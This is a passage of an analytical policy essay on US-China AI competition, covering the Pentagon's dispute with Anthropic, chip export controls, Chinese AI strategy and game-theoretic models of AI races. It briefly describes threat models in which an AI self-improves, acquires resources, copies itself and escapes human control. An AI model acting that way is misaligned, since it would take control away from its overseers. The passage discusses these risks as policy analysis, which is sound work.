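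On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy of using commercial AI for any lawful purpose, regardless of the manufacturer's restrictions. Anthropic refused to accept this and wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). In February, a government official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

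The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a security risk. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that a federal judge ruled for the company and called the Pentagon's treatment of it retaliation. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software in their weapons and control systems by September 1. Within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for the time being. In September the Pentagon was still preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, although the NSA had been allowed to keep using Mythos.

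The Pentagon may have refused Anthropic's terms because it wants fully autonomous weapons, and its budget request makes that plausible. It may also have objected to a supplier deciding what the military may do within the law. OpenAI's experience supports the second explanation. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like those it refused from Anthropic. The exact wording may differ in ways that matter, and the public feud between Amodei and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth may also have played a part.

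The dispute is hard to reconcile with an urgent race. A department that expected China to overtake it would have good reason to keep a supplier whose model its intelligence agency found so useful.

### What outsiders can classify

| Activity | How it could protect the United States | How it could threaten others | Classification from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing Pentagon software with Mythos | Removes flaws before attackers find them | The same skill finds flaws in foreign software | Defensive use |
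| Testing Mythos against foreign networks | Could give warning of an attack | Could prepare for sabotage | Offensive capability; purpose unknown |
| Chip export controls | Preserve a margin of safety | Hold back another country's economy and army | Cannot be classified |
| Drones and autonomous weapons | Could help to stop an invasion | Could help to carry one out | Cannot be classified without knowing the types and war plans |
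| Golden Dome | Stops incoming missiles | Could blunt retaliation after a first strike | Defensive in purpose, according to its owner; threatening if it works well |
| Frontier models for classified work | Could analyze warnings or manage supplies | Could select targets or plan attacks | Cannot be classified |

The table covers capabilities, purchases and restrictions. The public record described here does not include an American attack on China using AI.

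### Applying the signs of motive

It is unclear how large a lead American officials want. Trump wants the country to keep leading, and the Action Plan refers to dominance, but neither specifies how large a lead would be enough. The chip rule of January 2026 is more specific evidence, because it let China buy older chips in up to half the American quantity, which a government determined to get as far ahead as possible would not have allowed.

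The evidence on restraint is mixed too. Trump's speech in Shenzhen is the strongest evidence against a willingness to accept limits, because he ruled out international regulation in general terms. But he also agreed with Xi on human control of military decisions, and in September the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The promise about human control, as Bessent described it, can't be verified and would not slow AI development. Still, the United States has not clearly failed the test, because nobody has offered it a workable scheme for verified restraint.

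US purchases suggest both defensive and offensive motives, as the table shows. Golden Dome is the purchase most likely to alarm a nuclear rival, because a reliable missile shield would weaken that rival's deterrent. But the United States could want such a shield without having any plans for AGI.

The last sign of motive is how a government reacts when it learns that the rival it feared is weak or is not racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If American officials agreed and sped up anyway, fear of China would be a poor explanation for their choice. But the officials may disagree, and they have a reason to, because China's models are not far behind America's.

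### Speeches, doctrine and budgets

Trump's slogans are the weakest evidence of motive. He was addressing voters before the November elections, and "winning" could mean anything from higher exports to military supremacy. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax" and then told foreign leaders that the technology needs careful management. His words may still influence how China responds.

Written doctrine is better evidence because officials have to act on it. The January memo changed the Pentagon's terms for buying AI, which led to the dispute with Anthropic. However, an administration can write "dominance" into a plan covering trade, energy and defense without deciding what it would do with a decisive military advantage. The October 2026 memo founding the Justice Department's AI task force is a more modest example. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super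 Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it calls for American leadership to be "safeguarded against compromise" and for action against misuse by foreign states. These aims are protective, although they assume American leadership.

Spending is more reliable evidence of motive than language, but the $54 billion for autonomous warfare is only a request. It would be strong evidence of priorities if Congress appropriated it and the Pentagon spent it, though even then it would be evidence about drones more than about AGI. Export licenses may be the most useful evidence, because they forced officials to choose between revenue and a larger lead over China, and for several months officials chose revenue, within limits.

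### Three readings of the record

On one reading, the United States is a status quo power trying to deter a challenger. It already leads, and officials talk mostly about keeping that lead. Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first fits this reading, as do the NSA's repairs and the agreement on human control. But the status quo includes American primacy, so a country that wants only to keep what it has could still insist that nobody else catch up. To tell defensive from offensive motives, we would need to know whether the United States would accept parity with China if parity were safe, and none of the statements here shows that.

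A second interpretation is that the United States wants primacy for its own sake. The Action Plan's language supports this, and so does Trump's refusal to accept anything that might "control or stifle" the technology. The chip sales could also fit this view, since Kessler defended them as a way to strengthen the American ecosystem, and a country can seek commercial primacy by making others depend on its products. But the sales count against the stronger claim that Washington is pursuing a decisive strategic advantage, because they would have helped the country most able to prevent it.

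The third reading is that the policy is too inconsistent to reflect a single motive. In less than a year the government loosened its chip controls and then tightened them. The Commerce Department approved sales to a company that the Pentagon had linked to China's military. The Pentagon tried to expel an AI supplier while the NSA relied on that supplier's model. Some of this may have had little to do with strategy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule came amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and the prospect of intense congressional scrutiny. Nvidia's board had also just removed Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied hardest for the sales.

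The third reading fits the evidence best, but mainly as an account of means. Agencies disagreed about which chips to sell and which suppliers to trust, while the senior officials quoted here consistently wanted the United States to stay ahead. They may have had different reasons, and they could want a lead without having decided what it was for. A defensive policy could therefore become offensive later, because a future administration could inherit the capabilities without any agreed limit on their use.

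## Is China racing for the same prize, and how does it read American aims?

The defensive case for American speed depends on a rival that is racing or soon will be, and its advocates usually mean China. China certainly competes hard in AI, but evidence that it wants strong AI companies is easy to mistake for evidence that it is racing to AGI or superintelligence.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

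In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan did not define leadership as reaching AGI first. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the 2017 plan and its successors aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

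The main successor is the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy and daily life, with no single budget or project. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation, including everyday uses such as elderly care and smart homes. The science heading includes automated research and engineering, which could help a country build better AI.

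President Xi Jinping praised AI Plus in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that he encouraged open-source development and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programs over five years. These are ways to gain influence abroad as well as to grow at home.

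Some Chinese experts doubt that a breakthrough would decide the contest. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026), an article in the newspaper Global Times, reports on a talk by Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wu compared the competition to a marathon with a blurry finish line, and thought the winner would be the country that spread AI through its economy most efficiently. The scholar Di Dongsheng is more skeptical, and in *China's AI Strategy* likens the AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s.

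Official language is more competitive than this. Xi has told officials to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Yu (2026) notes that Xi has twice led Politburo study sessions on AI and considers its faster development a strategic question for China. Xi clearly wants China to be a leading AI power, though that could mean having the best factories and the most users.

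### Several races at once

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries, and that this is why Chinese companies are competing in several areas at once. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, attributes this range of competition to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's priorities.

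One area is efficiency, since Chinese labs have less computing power than American ones and try to get more out of it. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Chinese labs also store the numbers inside a model less precisely, so it needs less hardware to run, though this can reduce its quality. American labs use such methods too, but Chan thinks the methods are more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

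Another is adoption. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and adapt them. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that wide use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, people had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also finds that Chinese open models appear to have spread further than American ones, but cautions that nobody can count every copy. American companies still earn far more from their models.

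Chinese companies also put AI into physical products. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is a priority of the latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

Chan compares China's chipmaking program to the Manhattan Project. The program aims to build a supply chain that foreign export controls cannot stop. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent.

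Chan's claim about AGI is an expert's judgment based on policies and spending, made without access to the Politburo's private discussions. He does not think the rivalry is harmless, and in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* (July 2026) he described AI as "a contest between nations over global power and influence". This is compatible with his claim about AGI, because China could gain a great deal of power if much of the world ran on its models and robots. That would give Washington reasons to worry, but it would not leave the United States defenseless.

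Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence. They see no public sign, in what China says or does, that it is trying to build superintelligence first, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who goes further and writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

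The story that China is racing for AGI could be true even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about who promotes it. China's open models are better evidence against it. A government that believed a model would soon decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its companies give copies to its rival. However, a country loses little by publishing a model when its rival already has a better one. The openness would be stronger evidence if it continued after Chinese labs had taken the lead.

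### Evidence of larger ambitions

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI systems that can improve themselves. Advocates of racing expect such systems to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

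Chinese companies are not entirely separate from the state, although a founder's ambitions are not the government's. After Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.AI said it had done so. Some scholars also want the state to play a larger part in AGI. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying calls AGI a matter "of paramount strategic importance" and argues that limiting the state to supporting and regulating the industry looks increasingly inadequate. This is one scholar's opinion, but it suggests that people close to Chinese policy debates have considered a state-led effort.

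Chinese officials also know about the idea of runaway AI. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Aschenbrenner's 2024 view that Chinese leaders did not yet take AGI seriously is therefore out of date. But the warning is not evidence that China is trying to build such an AI.

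China's armed forces are interested in AI for attack as well as defense, as Chan told the committee. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described military AI in an April 2026 article as a key front in the technological rivalry between great powers. In September he argued that the war between the United States and Iran had shown how better AI helps on the battlefield. These are good reasons to expect China to buy more military AI, but they give little evidence about whether it is seeking AGI, because an army can use AI to find targets without AGI.

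Of the official statements, Chen's September article sounds most like a declaration of a race. In Cowhig's translation, it calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* translates the first phrase as "the main battleground", so its military tone depends partly on the translator. The newspaper also notes that Chen did not mention existential risks or slowing down.

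But Chen was writing about AI in general. In the same article, he calls for an "application-oriented approach" and describes a better life for the public as the ultimate goal of innovation. It is also his job to warn of foreign threats. The article is strong evidence that Beijing sees AI as a field of rivalry with the United States, but weak evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

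### What chip shortages and secrecy hide

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. As of April, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. This gap is a poorer guide than usual to how hard China is trying, because Chinese companies have less access to capital and cannot get enough advanced chips. The United States restricts sales of the best ones, and Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They have to repeat the printing steps on older machines, which ruins more chips and makes the rest expensive. These limits would lead China to spend modestly, work on efficiency and release cheap models whether or not its leaders wanted superintelligence.

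Low spending is weaker evidence that China is not racing to AGI when chips are scarce, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that China is racing at 30 percent. If China could buy all the chips it wanted, the chance of seeing such low spending might be 20 percent if it were racing and 95 percent if it were not. Seeing low spending should then lower the analyst's estimate to about 8 percent. But when chips are scarce, even a racing China would probably spend little, perhaps with a 90 percent chance. If the 95 percent figure stays the same, the estimate falls only to about 29 percent.

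A shortage of chips cannot explain everything China has done. When Washington agreed to sell H200 chips, Chinese companies wanted them, but their government held up deliveries to protect demand for Chinese processors. A government that expected AGI to arrive within a few years and settle who dominates the world should have taken every chip on offer. Beijing had some reason not to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off, but it could have reduced that risk by stockpiling. The delay is probably the best behavioral evidence against an all-out Chinese race, and Washington's approval of the sales is similar evidence about the United States.

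A government racing to superintelligence might say nothing about it, so public silence is weak evidence of restraint. Still, a large secret project would need some of China's scarce chips, leaving fewer for Alibaba or DeepSeek, but outsiders might not notice because those companies are short of chips anyway.

A secret project would also need researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Chinese researchers publish so much at the leading AI conferences that it would be easy to notice if they stopped. A small project could escape notice, but it would be less likely to win a race that depends on computing power.

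### How Beijing describes American motives

In his July speech, Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but Mint describes the remark as a veiled jab at American chip controls. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* quotes him saying AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". His complaint resembles Jervis's security dilemma as seen by a state that feels threatened by another's security measures.

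Chen has been blunter. In an article on cybersecurity, he accused unnamed countries of using their head start "to establish cyber hegemony" and urged China to guard against containment and suppression, China Daily reported. His April article named "hegemonic coercion" and the great power technology contest among six kinds of threat, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). By September 2026 he was warning that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, "monopolize" industry standards and build closed systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

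After Amodei called for slower AI development in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down too, but he also wanted to keep the chip controls and warned of grave danger if China led. A Chinese official could easily conclude that he wanted everyone to slow down with the United States still in front.

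Chinese scholars are often milder. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that the language of winning a race now dominates many American policy discussions, and that Washington increasingly justifies export controls, investment limits and technology alliances on national security grounds. Xiao accepts that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that treating every advance as one side's gain and the other's loss makes it harder to cooperate on safety when both countries most need to.

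Export controls are Beijing's best evidence that the United States wants to contain China. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Biden administration added broader controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chan says these measures "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese government and led it to seek self-sufficiency across the whole chip industry. The controls also hold back civilian companies, and some American advocates have said openly that they want as large a lead as possible.

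The export controls also fit a defensive motive, and the H200 approvals are hard to reconcile with the theory that Washington wants to contain China. Beijing can reply that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American companies. But if both refusing to sell chips and selling them count as signs of hostility, chip policy can't be used to test the theory.

Xi's complaint also applies to his own government. In the September article, Chen's "holistic approach to national security" covers political rumors and ideology as well as power grids and military secrets. The Communist Party treats threats to its rule as threats to the country, so it can see a foreign chatbot as a security problem.

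Some of Beijing's fears are more concrete. Chen singled out Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. American officials have described tests of Mythos against highly protected foreign networks, so his concern had a factual basis. Beijing responded by pushing Chinese companies to build something similar. They would probably have tried anyway for commercial reasons, but the government now had a security reason to hurry them.

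### What would show that China was racing?

Stronger evidence would have to be hard to explain by commerce, chip shortages or a general wish for technological independence.

| Possible sign | Why it would be informative | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| The government pools scarce chips for one or two giant training runs | It would be giving up uses across the economy for a better chance at AGI | No announced project; policy stresses application |
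| Leading labs stop publishing their best models and research | The state may regard them as strategic secrets | Most labs still publish models |
| The government takes every advanced chip it can get | Speed would matter more than self-reliance | It held up H200 deliveries |
| Leaders make AGI a national goal, with money and a deadline | Officials would have to act on it | Companies name AGI; national programs stress application |
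| Beijing refuses a workable scheme for verified restraint | It would be giving up safety for a chance to win | Nobody has offered one |

The most convincing sign that China was racing to AGI would be the government pooling companies' chips, because no company would want to give up its chips and the government would have to force them. A lab that stopped publishing might only want to charge for its models. Several of these changes together would be hard to dismiss, particularly if they followed a decision by the Party's top leaders.

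These signs would show that China was trying to reach AGI first, but only the last would show much about its motive. China's stated openness to international dialogue on AI safety is encouraging, but governments can talk about safety for years without accepting inspectors in their data centers.

### Would a late start make China's motive defensive?

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to begin an all-out race if the race narrative takes hold. If it did so in 2027, after several years of American speeches about winning, that would fit the behavior of a security-seeking state, which would hold back until its rival's effort frightened it into joining.

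China's chip program is a partial precedent. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan says American controls turned that ambition into an urgent national effort. Chan also read Chen's September warnings as a call to use AI faster to find weaknesses and defend against attackers, according to *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea Partidului Comunist* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian.

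Starting late does not prove that a state's motive is defensive. A state that sought dominance but had too few chips would also wait, and would begin once it had enough. Or a government might have dismissed AGI as fantasy, then wanted it for conquest after seeing that it was possible. The order of events shows what may have triggered the decision to race, but not what the state would do if it won.

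Mint reports that Chinese officials and labs are currently focused on catching up. That doesn't reveal whether China wants security or dominance, since either goal would require it to catch up first. What it did afterward would reveal more. If China raced only from fear, it should be willing to stop at parity, provided it could verify that the United States had stopped too.

If China started racing late, it would also be harder to judge the American claim to be racing defensively. Even if American racing had provoked China to start, American officials could cite the Chinese race as proof that they had been right all along. Their fear might be justified by then, even if it was exaggerated when they first acted on it.

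Taiwan complicates any claim that China's aims are defensive. Chen's list of threats includes Taiwanese separatism, because Beijing regards the island as part of China. China's leaders could sincerely describe using AI in an invasion as protecting their own territory, while Taiwan's people would experience the invasion as conquest. Even if China began its AI program in response to an American one, it could still use the program to invade Taiwan.

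## Why might two states that want only safety still race?

The United States and China could end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other, because each has to guess what the other will do and a wrong guess could leave it at the other's mercy. With game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, we can work out how much a state would have to trust its rival before it held back.

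### How much trust does restraint take?

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each state chooses whether to race or hold back without knowing what its rival will do, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Value to a security-seeking state | Value to a dominance-seeking state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

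The security-seeking state prefers to hold back if its rival does, because 4 is better than 3, and to race if its rival races, because 2 is better than 0. Two such states are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is more than 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back and it would much prefer that both held back.

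The dominance-seeking state races whatever it expects, because 5 is better than 4 and 2 is better than 0.

Suppose a security-seeking state doesn't know whether its rival seeks security or dominance. A dominance-seeking rival will certainly race, so the state races too if it thinks there is less than a 2/3 chance that its rival is security-seeking. An outside observer then can't tell it apart from a dominance-seeking state, because both race.

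Even 2/3 confidence that a rival wants only security may not be enough, because such a rival has doubts of its own. Suppose the state is 80 percent sure that its rival wants only security, and thinks such a rival would be 80 percent likely to trust it and hold back. The chance of restraint is then 64 percent, which is below 2/3, so the state races. Two states can therefore fall into the security dilemma even when each thinks the other probably wants only security.

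### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams are already racing to build AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

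A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that is above 1. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

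| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, because a team that could accept a rival's success has less reason to cut corners on safety. But a state can have high enmity without wanting to dominate. If it expects a victorious rival to conquer it, it may think losing is almost as bad as a disaster, and it will then cut corners as readily as an ambitious state would.

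Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If a government thinks the loss from extinction, compared with winning, would be ten times the loss from defeat, its enmity is only 0.1. For two such governments that know each other's capabilities, this lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 67 percent to about 10 percent.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When they know everything about them, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, but one that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe. This partly supports the argument that a comfortable lead allows time for safety. However, halving enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead.

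Inspections can build trust by confirming that a rival is keeping a promise, but if they also reveal that the rival is close behind, the leading side has a new reason to take risks.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If μ, the relative importance of capability, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take large risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

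### RAND's condition for a prisoner's dilemma

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as given. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when countries would want to speed up. In their model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and get a benefit, A. The other gets a smaller benefit, B, from using the technology later.

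Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both face a combined danger, c, of misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not therefore gains, before paying the cost:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates regardless of what the other does. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2.

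| Outcome for one country | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |

A country always does better to accelerate when the cost is 1, but when the cost is 3, it does better to keep to the baseline if its rival does. With these payoffs, it should keep to the baseline only when the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain divided by the cost, which is again 2/3. If the cost were 20, any chance above 10 percent would be enough.

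But however great the harm, a country that is certain its rival will accelerate does better to accelerate too. The rival's acceleration exposes both countries to the danger anyway, so holding back only reduces the chance of winning. This result assumes that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game. In the example, if the second country's acceleration increased the harm by more than 2, each country would do better to hold back even if its rival were racing.

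In another version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the cautious path pays well. The example with a cost of 1 illustrates this, assuming that countries stick to whatever pace they choose. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn only about 0.05 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 1 more. Two countries could therefore behave cautiously for years and begin to race as AGI came near, without any change in what they wanted.

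### Why Katzke and Futerman expect a trust dilemma

In RAND's model, somebody still builds AGI even at the baseline pace. Katzke and Futerman consider a stricter restraint, in which neither country tries to build superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the race for it would be so dangerous that a rational state would prefer not to race.

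The first danger is war. A country that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has good reason to bomb or sabotage the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centers and the electricity they use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that requires a very close race, with no spare time for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead", because a larger lead gives China more reason to attack.

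If the project survives, its owners might lose control of the system. Few systems would be more dangerous to lose control of than one that could defeat every army. A decisive advantage also requires very fast improvement, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the owners did keep control, a few of them would have enough power to end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that even a country racing alone could expect little benefit. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, presumably by mistake, since this contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a 1 in 9 chance of doing the same.

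Katzke and Futerman disagree with people who see a prisoner's dilemma mainly about how much the first country gains and how likely racing is to bring disaster for everyone. Abraham and colleagues leave both questions open. They also treat the size of the prize and the cost of disaster as independent, though they suggest future work could link the two. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on that link, since a more powerful system would be both a bigger prize and a bigger danger. But the link doesn't prove that the danger outweighs the prize. Someone who thinks engineers can probably control superintelligence could accept all of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about its power and still expect a prisoner's dilemma.

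In the illustration, the dominance-seeking state values racing alone at 5 and always races. Suppose its scientists convince it that racing could end in catastrophe, and it lowers that value to 3. It now has the same payoffs as the security-seeking state, and will hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 2/3 likely to do so. It would still choose to dominate if it could do so safely, so a state's restraint may reflect fear of the technology rather than peaceful intentions.

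Katzke and Futerman's third danger, concentrated power, is the least convincing reason for governments to hold back. It would be terrible for most citizens, but leaders who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, is unlikely to be deterred because superintelligence would make it harder to remove from power.

### Does the fear of disaster slow a race?

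A government may build a technology it considers extremely dangerous if it fears that a rival will build it anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control and ending humanity. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, with results just as bad for American survival. If the United States cares only about national survival, it will build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also think that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

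Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect the choice to deploy first. Each of two players can deploy AGI first or let the other do so, and if the system fails, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it. Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of working, the winner's prize is 100, deployment costs 10 and each player would lose 200 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10, or −60, while waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −100. If each player would lose 2,000 instead, the figures are −960 and −1,000, so deploying first is still better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss.

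A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it expects its own system to work 60 percent of the time and its rival's only 50 percent, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 250 when a disaster would mean a loss of 2,000. Tan calls this extra incentive, which grows with the size of the disaster, a "saviour premium". Anthropic's belief that Chinese labs are less careful could have this effect, so the people most worried about AI might be the most eager to build it first.

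Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will still deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. If waiting gave the rival the confidence to spend longer on safety, the size of the disaster would matter again. His result is compatible with RAND's, because Abraham and colleagues also find that a shared danger is no reason to hold back from a rival that is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues show how fear might stop a race from starting, while Tan studies its last stage. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because they leave the winner's prize intact. OpenAI's forced pauses in 2026 are weak evidence against this, because they were brief and OpenAI is a company, with less at stake than a state.

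*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that fear of catastrophe can stop a state from racing even when its rival races. The paper assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A state that pauses can still win, and would do so safely, so pausing makes the world somewhat safer even if the rival continues. The paper's "pause" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to stopping.

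Suppose two states are level, losing is worth nothing and winning safely is worth 1. If they are fairly sure that the more capable state will win, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

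Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a careful state then has a better chance of beating a hasty one.

A state that is ahead may pause while its rival keeps racing. For example, if the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both go at the same pace, it pauses whatever its rival does once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6. Amodei fears a similar outcome if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

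Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see AI as dangerous, which makes mutual restraint more plausible. Most of their evidence comes from polls, experts' statements and government initiatives between 2023 and 2025. It is strong evidence that the public is concerned, but weaker evidence that the leaders who would choose between restraint and racing are too, since Trump has called such warnings a "hoax".

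### What the models leave out

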